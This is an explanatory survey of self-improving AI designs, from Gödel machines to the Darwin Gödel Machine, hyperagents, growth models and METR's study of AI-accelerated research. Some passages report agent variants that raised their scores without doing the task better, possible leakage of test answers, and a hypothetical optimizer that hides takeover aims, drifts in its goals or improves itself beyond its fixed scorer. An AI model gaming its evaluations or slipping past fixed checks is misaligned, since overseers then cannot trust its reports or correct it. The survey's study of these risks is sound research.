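Logical induction gives a reasoner good reason to rely on its own later beliefs, without contradiction. But the guarantees hold in the limit, so they do not bound the error on any given day. They also concern the same reasoner after more calculation, whereas a self-improving machine has to judge a successor with different code, and decide what to do as well as what to believe.

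### Attempts to build the machine

In 2006 Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical implementation of the Gödel machine existed yet. He thought building one would probably require choosing the initial axioms and proof searcher carefully. Several recent systems use its central idea, that a change must meet a strict condition before the machine adopts it, but their conditions are weaker than a proof of the target theorem.

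Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replaced proof with statistical evidence. The user sets a limit, such as 5%, on the chance that the system will ever accept a change that is not an improvement. The system divides this limit among its tests. It might allow 2.5% for the first test and half as much for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth test may then wrongly accept a change in only about one case in 20,000, so it requires much stronger evidence and may reject a real improvement. The guarantee depends on the tests being valid and covers only the measure of success that the user chose.

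*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) kept formal proof but changed what the system has to prove. The system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and it can modify its own rules for running them. Every modification must come with a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks proofs.

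For example, the expression `(2 3 4)` normally has no meaning, because 2 is not a function. One modification makes a number in that position multiply whatever follows, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24 and `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The system accepts this change with its proof. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because `(+ 1 2)` would become 6. The interpreter has a tower of levels, and the system can also change the rule for accepting modifications at one level if the level above allows it.

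Amin's system avoids the Löbian obstacle by requiring proof only that a change preserves old results, which is a claim about how two programs behave. The system doesn't have to prove that its future proofs are true, and the Lean kernel stays outside the tower. The proof rules out only one kind of damage, so a useless addition that preserves old results would pass as easily as a useful one.

Other systems use proofs but don't apply them to their own modifications. The agents in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) rewrite the procedure they use to search for proofs, inside a runtime they cannot change. Lean checks their proofs but not the rewrites. A proof that passes is reliable evidence that the agent solved that problem, but it doesn't prove that the new procedure will do better on the next one.

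### What AI-written proofs change

The Gödel machine's initial searcher would have been hopelessly slow at finding proofs. Language models now write proofs that Lean accepts, including proofs about software. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites several AI systems for such work, including Goedel-Code-Prover. A model can propose a change and write the accompanying proof, and nobody has to trust the model because Lean's kernel will reject a faulty proof. This removes much of the practical objection to Schmidhuber's design wherever people can state precisely what a change should achieve.

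For most improvements, theorem provers cannot supply the proof that the Gödel machine requires. A proof can establish that a new sorting routine always returns a sorted list, but proving that an agent will do better on next month's tasks requires axioms that describe those tasks, and a better prover does not make the axioms more accurate.

Comparing a rewrite with continuing to search may even get harder if a language model proposes the changes, because the machine then has to prove something about what that model would propose later. The hardware axioms determine the answer in principle, but the obvious way to work it out is to run the model.

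Löb's theorem applies no matter how quickly a system produces proofs. A system like Amin's could adopt a faster kernel given a proof that the new kernel accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one. But it could not prove from the kernel's axioms that every theorem the new kernel accepts is true.

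## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that edit their own code

A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests seems useful for a program that writes software, but a tool designed for one setup may make the program perform worse in another. Their system rewrites its own code, runs the new version on programming tasks and counts how many it solves.

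The system consists of *coding agents*, which give a language model a task and let it read files, edit them and run commands until it finishes. The code around the model, often called the scaffold, contains the model's instructions, its tools and the order of the steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites only the scaffold. Since the scaffold is ordinary Python code, an agent can work on it like any other programming task. Solomonoff's 1985 design also treated updating as an ordinary task.

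### One cycle

The system starts with a single simple agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other can view or overwrite a whole file but not part of one. Each cycle on SWE-bench, the harder of the two sets of test tasks, then goes as follows:

1. The system draws a parent at random from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the records of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
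3. The parent carries out the request on its own code. The edited code is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. The strongest agents go on to another 140.
5. The system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

An agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

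1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

and its chance of becoming the parent is proportional to this weight. Suppose the archive holds an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, one that solves 40% and has one child, and one that solves 20% and has none. Their weights are about 0.10, 0.13 and 0.05, so their chances are 35%, 48% and 17%. The best agent is not the most likely parent because the system has already built on it four times.

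A new agent can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. A low score only makes it less likely to be chosen as a parent later. This mattered in the main experiment, where two of the best agent's ancestors, at cycles 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which undoes a change unless rewards come in faster afterwards, would probably have reversed both steps.

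One of the most productive changes gave the editing tool a command that replaces a piece of text if it occurs exactly once in the file. Many later agents built on this change. Another agent responded to a similar request by adding the ability to edit particular lines and words, and Zhang and colleagues found that such differences in implementation can greatly affect performance. Other changes made the agent try again if its solution was empty or altered only test files. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, one of the laboratories involved, also lists generating several solutions and ranking them, and keeping a history of failed attempts.

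### What no agent can edit

The weights of the language models stay fixed, as do the rules for choosing parents and filling the archive, the tasks, the scoring, and the number of cycles (80 in these experiments). The agents also run in a sandbox, a closed environment with time limits. Zhang and colleagues left the weights alone because training a language model takes so much computation. They kept the selection rule fixed for a similar reason, though it is also code that an agent could in principle edit.

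The agents cannot change o1 or its instructions either. Because o1 decides what each parent should improve and the parent decides only how, the system is less self-directed than its name suggests.

The model o1 also receives the official tests for the failed task, which the agents do not have while solving it, so answers could have leaked into the new code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this. The best agents also did better on tasks from a benchmark not used in their development, which is stronger evidence against leakage than the inspection.

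### How much of the gain comes from self-modification

Zhang and colleagues ran the full system, along with versions that lacked one of its parts, on two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, while Polyglot has smaller exercises in six programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
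| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Comparing the full system with the version in which the starting agent makes every edit isolates the effect of self-improvement. That version still searches for better agents, but its editor never improves. It achieved 19 of the 30 percentage points that the full system gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the gain needed no self-modification in the strict sense. Letting improved agents make the edits added the remaining 11 and 10 points.

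Removing the archive hurt performance more. Without it, a single poor edit becomes the starting point for all later edits, and on Polyglot this version made no progress. Keeping the archive but always building on the best agent recovers much of the loss. This greedy variant follows the Self-Improving Coding Agent, another system from 2025, in which the best agent so far edits the code for the next round (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026).

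The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the versions ran for the same number of cycles but used very different amounts of computation. A run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. Second, Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A 10-point advantage on Polyglot is therefore probably real, but SWE-bench has no similar check.

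The share of children that could still edit code is more direct evidence that the agents became better editors. It was 51.3% (about 41 of 80) in the full system and 32.5% (about 26 of 80) in the version where the starting agent made every edit. Later agents broke their own code less often, which is a modest form of recursive self-improvement.

The improved scaffolds also worked with other models, but the gains varied. Zhang and colleagues took the best SWE-bench agent, which had developed with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The starting scaffold solved 19.0% of the tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the agents had developed with OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.0% with the starting scaffold and 33.3% with the improved one. The researchers conclude that the improvements generalize across models, but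 the Polyglot result hardly supports this. It suggests that some of the changes made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that a stronger model does not have.

The best SWE-bench agent was about as good as what was then the leading human-designed open-source agent, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. Both results date from when language models were much weaker. Zhang and colleagues accept that stronger models need simpler scaffolds on such benchmarks, but they expect tools, memory and parallel work to remain useful for harder tasks.

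### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Two years earlier, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had already built a scaffold that rewrote itself. They started with a short program, the *improver*, that takes a scoring function and a piece of code, asks a language model for better versions of the code, and returns the version with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can be its own input. If *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds and *L* is the language model, then

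*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

Here *û* is an improver's score. The system calculates it by running the improver on solutions to some ordinary tasks and averaging the scores of the results.

One of these tasks was to find a pattern in noisy data. Each example was a string of ten bits with a label showing whether a hidden selection of the bits contained an odd number of ones, but some labels were wrong. With GPT-4 as the language model, the improver got better over the first few rounds. An improver developed on this task also helped with five others. One of those was to divide a network in two, cutting as many links as possible. Solutions from the original improver scored 58.7%, and those from the new one scored 74.2%.

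With the weaker GPT-3.5, performance fell from round to round on average. Some of its proposals, such as replacing text at random in a small share of lines, did little harm to short solutions but ruined the improver, which was longer and so more likely to break. In other runs, the system selected an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged. This prevented any further improvement, because in the next round the improver would return its own code unchanged.

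In STOP, the code that compares candidates and picks one is part of the improver, so the system can rewrite it, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps that code fixed. GPT-4 used this to introduce several standard search methods, including one that keeps the three best solutions and varies how much it explores. The scoring function and the model stay fixed. Because the model is fixed, Zelikman and colleagues declined to call the result full recursive self-improvement. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so it cannot return to an earlier version after a bad round.

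### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of programs that solve an outside problem and does not edit its own code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model makes altered copies of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores them. The user also writes the instructions and the first program, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The evaluator, instructions and first program stay fixed while the population changes.

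AlphaEvolve still belongs in this comparison because of the problems people have given it. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data center scheduling, circuit design, and kernels for matrix multiplication, which are the short routines a chip uses to multiply large tables of numbers. Training a language model consists largely of such multiplications, so a faster kernel can speed up the training of the kind of model that AlphaEvolve uses to write its programs. Engineers would have to install the kernel and train a new model before AlphaEvolve could benefit.

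This route fits Solomonoff's remark well. AlphaEvolve can improve a kernel without information about which models will later run on it, just as his machine could compress a record without information about what the code was for.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high score as a sign that an agent will produce good children. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score often doesn't match the quality of its children. The team, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, includes Schmidhuber.

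One proposal is to judge an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of its tasks and its two children solve 30% and 32%. Agent B solves 35%, and its two children solve 45% and 50%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule makes A about one and a half times as likely as B to be the next parent. A rule based on descendants' performance favors B, whose children average 47.5%, compared with 31% for A's.

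This revives an idea from Schmidhuber's learners of the 1990s, in which a change got credit for rewards that arrived after later changes. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem by Wang and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a system with the true value of their measure could simulate a Gödel machine. Real systems have to estimate this value from the agents they have tested, because it depends on descendants that do not exist yet.

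The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine matched or beat human-designed agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot while using much less computation. The language model again stays the same. People replaced the selection rule with a better one, which the agents still can't change.

Later systems vary other parts of the design. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a software problem. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) applies "comparative evolution", a term from its title, to coding agents.

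### Hyperagents: opening the modification procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on programming being both the skill it tests and the skill it needs to improve itself. An agent that gets better at writing poetry may be no better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues remove the fixed step in which o1 decides what to change. The meta agent inside each hyperagent makes that decision instead, and it can edit its own instructions, tools, memory and control flow.

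The researchers tested the system on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 cycles, the hyperagents predicted 71% of the conference decisions correctly, compared with 0% for the original Darwin Gödel Machine. When people rewrote the o1 prompt to suit these tasks, the older system reached 59%, which was no longer significantly different statistically from the hyperagents' result. The hyperagents had therefore made roughly the improvements that a human designer would otherwise have had to make.

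Guessing between "accept" and "reject" gets about half the answers right, so a score of zero suggests that the agents never learned to answer in the required form. The researchers confirm this for the starting agent. With the meta agent held fixed, the median score was also zero. The comparison shows that agents with editable meta agents answered in the required form more reliably, but it doesn't measure how much better their judgement was.

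The transfer to grading olympiad mathematics is better evidence that the meta agents became better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues froze the meta agents and gave each 50 attempts to build a grader. The best graders built by the original meta agent had a median score of 0.0, while those built by meta agents that had worked on tasks involving papers and robots had a median of 0.63. Graders built by agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine scored about zero on the same test.

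Some of this advantage came from record keeping. Without being told to, hyperagents built tools that tracked the scores of earlier versions and stored notes for later ones. According to one note, version 66 was accepting 94% of papers after the previous change had overcorrected for harshness. The meta agent then tightened the criteria.

The advantage shrank when the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 cycles on mathematics, runs that began with experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience gave the system a head start, but there is no sign that the gap widened, as it would if each improvement sped up the next.

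In a preliminary experiment, the hyperagents could also edit the rule for choosing parents, which began as a random draw. In every run they soon replaced it with a version of a standard method that balances choosing high-scoring options against trying those with few trials. The average score across the two tasks was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the editable rule and 0.53 with a rule written by people. This order is plausible, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

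### What the agents are told about their own code

Solomonoff's answer rested on two conditions: nobody tells the machine that it is working on itself, and the machine cannot obtain or use that information. The newer systems come closer to meeting the first condition than one might expect. Researchers give the agents their own code, but the published prompts leave out whose code it is.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the prompt for o1 refers to "the coding agent" in the third person. The parent then receives the location of some code and a problem to solve, in the same form as a benchmark task. Hyperagents start with the instruction to "modify any part of the codebase" at a given location. In STOP, the improver's code goes where a solution to any other task would go.

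The second condition clearly fails. A Darwin Gödel Machine agent can read all the code it is editing, including a setting named `self_improve` and the template for the instructions it has just received. A capable language model can infer from these that it is editing its own code. Hyperagents also receive the results of earlier versions and the number of cycles left, and they use such information in their notes to later versions. Gödel Agent, a system from 2024, goes further by replacing parts of its program while it runs. Ren and colleagues list "self-awareness" among the things it does.

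None of these systems ran into a paradox as a result. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents avoid one for the same reason the puzzle program does. The parent edits text, and the text does nothing until the system later runs it as a separate program. This would still be true if the prompt told the agent that the code was its own. Telling the agent might affect which edits it makes, and the hyperagents' notes suggest that such information can help.

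These systems support Solomonoff's claim that the machine need not be told that it is improving a description of itself. But withholding this fact offers little protection against circular judgement, because an agent that can read and understand its own code can work out that the code is its own. Zhang and colleagues instead protect the scores by keeping the evaluation outside the code that agents can edit.

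### Tests in place of proofs

Testing lets these systems find improvements that a Gödel machine would almost certainly miss. For example, nobody has axioms from which to prove that a language model makes fewer mistakes when it replaces a few lines than when it rewrites a whole file, but sixty test tasks are enough to show that it probably does. Testing also avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, because the system runs its successor and checks the results instead of having to prove that the successor reasons correctly.

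The archive lets the Darwin Gödel Machine recover from bad edits. In a Gödel machine, a bad rewrite may delete the code that could have reversed it, so the machine needs certainty before accepting one. Nearly half the children in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run could no longer edit code, but the system lost only the resources spent producing and testing them.

A test can't provide a guarantee, and choosing the best of many results makes the problem worse. Suppose 41 agents are equally good, each with a 40% chance of solving any task. If each attempts 60 tasks, the luckiest will solve about 54%. Another 140 tasks would bring its overall score down to about 44%, so it makes sense to retest the highest-scoring agents. Real scores vary less, because some tasks are easy or hopeless for every agent.

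The Polyglot results show a drop of this kind. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that had guided the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent, which nobody had picked for its score, solved 14.0% and 14.2%. Luck may account for part of the drop, and the rest may come from changes that suited those 50 tasks. The full-benchmark score is more reliable, and it still shows a large improvement. Unlike the statistical version of the Gödel machine by Wu and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine sets no limit on the chance of accepting a false improvement.

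A test also covers less than the Gödel machine's target theorem, which takes into account a rewrite's effect on every later rewrite. A benchmark score measures only what an agent can do now, which is why Wang and colleagues found a gap between agents' scores and their descendants' performance. Their measure captures some of the later effects that the theorem would have covered.

In these experiments, some variants raised their scores without doing the task better. Requiring proofs would not have solved this problem, because a Gödel machine proves only that a change increases the utility its programmers wrote down. If that utility leaves out something they care about, a valid proof can support a harmful change.

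Finally, testing requires tasks that the system can repeat cheaply and safely. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot, and a failed attempt damaged nothing outside the sandbox. Schmidhuber had in mind a machine with a single life, which would have neither advantage.

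## Does a fixed search procedure limit recursive self-improvement?

Nearly all the designs so far keep the search procedure or the acceptance test fixed. If fixed parts limit improvement, none of these designs could lead to the "intelligence explosion" that Good (1965) predicted in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it could design a better machine, which could do the same. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

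The argument needs a further premise, because an endless series of improvements can add up to only a small total gain. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale and its successors gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but none reaches 120. Yampolskiy (2015) explains in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* that the philosopher David Chalmers made the missing premise explicit: a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine.

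### Solomonoff's growth model

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put a similar idea into equations. He imagined machines as capable as human computer scientists, which people could buy and set to work on computer science. Let *c* be the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

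d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Here *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers. If *R* is 0.1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community. Computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Humans alone had been doubling it every four years, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

The two equations together give d*x*/d*t* = (*A*/*R*)·*c*·d*c*/d*t*, and therefore

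d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2.

Because of the *c*² term, the community becomes infinitely large in finite time. That takes about 4.5 years if *R* is 1, 11 years if *R* is 0.1, and 21 years if it is 0.01. (Solomonoff's printed figures are about 0.1 years higher.) Most of the growth comes at the end. If *R* is 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, but only about one more year to reach a hundred times its original size.

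Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, though he thought hundredfold growth very likely. He said the weakest assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. It had done so only because of radically new technologies, and beyond the few then in sight, he had only past performance to go on.

The way research is done stays fixed in the model, since *A* is constant. The explosion comes from adding researchers, and from assuming that each doubling of *x* takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead takes twice as much research as the one before, the second equation becomes d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*/*x*, and both quantities grow only exponentially. With *R* at 0.1, they eventually double about every 5.3 years. If the difficulty rises faster than this, growth is slower than exponential. So under a fixed way of doing research, growth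 can explode or gradually slow down, depending on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

### Reasons to expect modest improvement

Yampolskiy distinguishes three degrees of change. A program may modify itself without getting better, as a computer virus does to avoid detection. It may improve itself by tuning its parameters while keeping the same basic algorithm. Or it may repeatedly replace its algorithm with one that is better at making the next replacement. He calls only the third kind recursive self-improvement, and he wrote that no working example of it existed.

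He expected mere tuning to run into diminishing returns quickly. His example is a program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own code. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. The percentages are illustrative, but the pattern makes sense because such an optimizer preserves what a program does. The faster version therefore looks for the same shortcuts as the original and only finds them sooner. It would do better if it used the time it saved to look for shortcuts that the original had no time to find.

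Yampolskiy also asks whether a program could improve itself in isolation. A standard result about code length seems to strictly limit this. The contents of a closed program's memory after *n* steps depend only on the program and the number *n*, so the shortest description of those contents is at most about log₂ *n* bits longer than the program. A program of a million bits that runs for 10¹⁸ steps can add only about 60 bits of information to itself.

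This limit is real, but it doesn't account for running time. A short program can contain the rules of chess and a procedure for checking every possible game, though the check would never finish in practice. A closed program that started there and found a fast way to choose the same moves would add almost no information but become vastly more useful. Such a program cannot learn facts that its original code and data leave open, such as which problems people will bring it next. The limit also applies to a closed program that rewrites every line of itself, so it is no reason to blame a fixed search procedure in particular. Solomonoff's problem solver was not closed anyway, because people kept giving it new problems.

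Other skeptics relied on experience. In 2007 Hall examined the charge that hoping for unlimited self-improvement is a "bootstrap fallacy". For half a century, programs that learned from experience had failed to get beyond a predefined area, while more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Even AM and Eurisko, which came closest, eventually stopped making progress. Hall also considered the argument that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee.

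The argument from inductive bias bears most directly on fixed procedures. To learn quickly, a system has to favor some hypotheses over others, and the more strongly it favors them, the more of the others it will miss. Hall replied that individual scientists get stuck in this way too, but the scientific community can try many biases until one fits. He saw no upper bound on what science can learn, and a machine that emulated the whole community would have no such bound either. He concluded that unlimited improvement is possible, though it would take a community of machines at the level of research scientists.

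Science is good evidence that learning can continue for a long time, but weaker evidence that it can speed itself up, because the number of scientists has also grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. The record of failed programs is also an unreliable guide. It led Hall to expect that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming turned out to be one of the things language models do best.

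### How much an unchanged search can gain

Each bit saved in describing a solution halves the time Levin search needs, so saving ten bits makes the search about a thousand times faster. The search takes less than four times *t*/*p*, where *t* is the time needed to test the solution and *p* is the solution's probability. Rewriting the search procedure to reach *t*/*p* would therefore help no more than shortening the solution's description by two bits.

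The savings can also build on each other. Suppose each of ten problems needs everything in the previous solution plus 15 new bits, and a test takes a millisecond. From scratch, the tenth solution takes 150 bits, and *t*/*p* is about 10³⁴ years. Now suppose the machine uses the same search procedure but gives each solution a five-bit name as soon as it finds it. Each new solution then takes 20 bits, or about 17 minutes, and all ten problems take under three hours of *t*/*p*.

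Gains of this size require problems that have something in common. Most possible strings have no regularity to exploit, and fewer than one in 500,000 can be compressed by at least 20 bits. Solomonoff recognized that each solution must also be close to earlier ones. Finding 40 new bits at once would take 35 years.

Storing solutions also slows the search. With a million equally likely names, each name takes 20 bits instead of five, and a problem that took 17 minutes now takes more than a year. The machine therefore has to learn which old solutions are relevant to which problems, which requires a better form of distribution as well as more entries.

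Finally, however many bits are saved, the search takes at least as long as a single test. If a test means training a large model for a week, even a machine that guesses right the first time needs a week to confirm it.

A fixed search procedure therefore need not keep improvement modest. In Solomonoff's design, the order of the problems, the form of the distribution and the amount of computation testing requires matter much more. A fixed acceptance test can limit improvement, however, because no amount of searching will correct a test that favors the wrong changes.

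### A proposal to make the fixed part a safeguard

Even if fixed parts do not prevent large gains, they may still keep the result safe. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* (2012), a post by jacobt on the forum LessWrong, suggested growing a powerful problem solver with such fixed parts. It would be an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, and would handle problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a proof or designing a chip to a specification.

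People write the first *optimizer*, a program that takes a problem and returns an answer. A fixed scorer runs it on a set of training problems. Each answer earns between 0 and 1, minus a small penalty for every step of computing time. The scorer adds up the results, subtracts 0.1 for each unit of the optimizer's compressed length, and divides by the number of problems. The length penalty is meant to stop the optimizer from memorizing answers.

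A fixed loop then gives the optimizer the problem of writing a better optimizer. If the result scores higher, it replaces the old one. If not, the loop doubles the time limit and tries again, much as Levin search does. For example, a replacement that gains 10 points across 1,000 training problems but is 50 units longer is accepted, because the extra length subtracts only 5 points, while one with the same gain that is 200 units longer is rejected.

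jacobt argued that this system would be too short-sighted to scheme. A change survives only if it raises the score immediately, so the optimizer gains nothing by giving up some performance now to acquire power later. He accepted that an optimizer might exploit a bug in the scorer, and proposed cutting the computer off from the internet while it runs. He considered deliberate misuse by people the greatest danger.

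Commenters doubted that the system would improve much, since a rule that accepts only immediate gains can get stuck where every small change makes things worse. jacobt replied that the optimizer would eventually find any better version, if only by brute force. That would be true if the search procedure were fixed, as it is in Solomonoff's design, but here the optimizer does the searching, and it can replace itself with a version that never tries some candidates.

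Other commenters disputed that the design was safe. One asked what would happen if the first optimizer were something like a simulated human brain that understood the setup and wanted to take over the world. It could do well on every training problem and pass its aims on to its successor. jacobt answered that people should not start with such a program. The commenter replied that a program capable of driving this much self-improvement would look nothing like ordinary machine learning, so it was a large assumption that it would have no aims.

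Selection can also produce goals that nobody specified. Natural selection favored humans only for leaving descendants, yet some humans came to care about souls in heaven. jacobt conceded that such "goal drift" was possible and that he did not know how likely it was.

Another objection was that the official loop might soon become irrelevant. If improving oneself while working is a good way to solve problems, the system may produce an optimizer that improves itself internally as it works. The scorer would still score the optimizer's answers, but not the changes it makes to itself along the way.

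### Does the procedure determine the product?

These objections share a sound point. A fixed acceptance test determines which results count as good, but many different programs can produce the same results. Suppose an optimizer contains an unwanted rule that applies only to problems outside the training set, and the rule adds 20 units of length, which lowers the score by 2 points out of 1,000. An optimizer with the rule will still win if it earns 3 more points than its rival. A shorter version without the rule would score higher still, but it can win only if the search finds it.

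How far the fixed parts determine the machine's behavior depends on what they let it change. The puzzle program can change only the order of four methods, so it will try only those four, whatever table it adopts. jacobt's system can change a program that can do anything within its time limit, and the fixed scorer leaves most of that program's behavior open. Letting a machine change only a table makes the result more predictable but rules out most of the improvements a new program could bring. Meeting Good's proviso that the machine be docile therefore requires something other than the search procedure.

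### Research with people in the loop

In AI laboratories, a different kind of self-improvement is now under way, with models helping to develop their successors. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied its effects in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing researchers and analyzing internal data, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

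METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks, is 1.9, but it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

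Doubling the pace of progress probably takes much more than twice as much research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the amount in steps. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods, so methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. If both matter equally, labor must rise by the square of that speedup, to between four and nine times its old level. Because researchers now use up the easier ideas faster, the figure today may be nearer ten. If AI's help stayed at that level, progress would gradually slow again.

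Fast progress alone therefore does not show that improvement sustains itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Suppose a gain in ability could make later research 10% more productive, but only 60% of that benefit survives testing and integration, leaving 6%. Suppose also that the remaining problems become 8% harder. The ratio is 6/8, so three quarters of the gain carries over to the next cycle and a little over half to the one after. If 90% of the benefit survived, the ratio would be 9/8 and the gain would grow from cycle to cycle.

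Burtsev's model also implies that self-amplification eventually stops within a fixed research paradigm, until a new idea makes further improvement possible. But this follows from his assumption that each paradigm has a limit, and we can't use the model to find the limit of the present one.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback in September 2026. They calculated that a one-point rise on a standard index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Their rough estimate of the actual effect was 9%, and they thought it was rising. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's report two months later found no strong bottlenecks or diminishing returns so far. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore a real possibility,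 but nobody has yet demonstrated it.

This process differs in almost every respect from one program searching over its own description. Solomonoff's problem solver edits one part of itself and uses a fixed count of bits to judge whether the new version is better. A laboratory trains a new model, often with new data and a different design, and uses no single test to decide whether to keep it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) explains that people still choose what to work on, assess the ideas and results, and make the final decisions about expanding, halting or releasing a system. They can also change a test when a model learns to exploit it. If models take over more of that judging, the worry about circular judgement will apply to the laboratory as a whole.

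Yampolskiy called such a mixture of people and programs "indirect" recursive improvement, and hesitated to call it self-improvement at all while the scientists stayed the same. The mixture resembles Solomonoff's growth model more than his problem solver, since people and machines form one research community whose results make the machines more productive. But the model treats a machine as equal to a person at every part of the work. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its system was like a research intern and, given a clear task and supervision, could do work that would take a skilled researcher several days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that coding agents were speeding up AI research but were better at some parts of it than at others.

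Such unevenness can slow the whole process. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speedup is only about 3.6 times, and people spend most of their time on the part AI cannot yet do.
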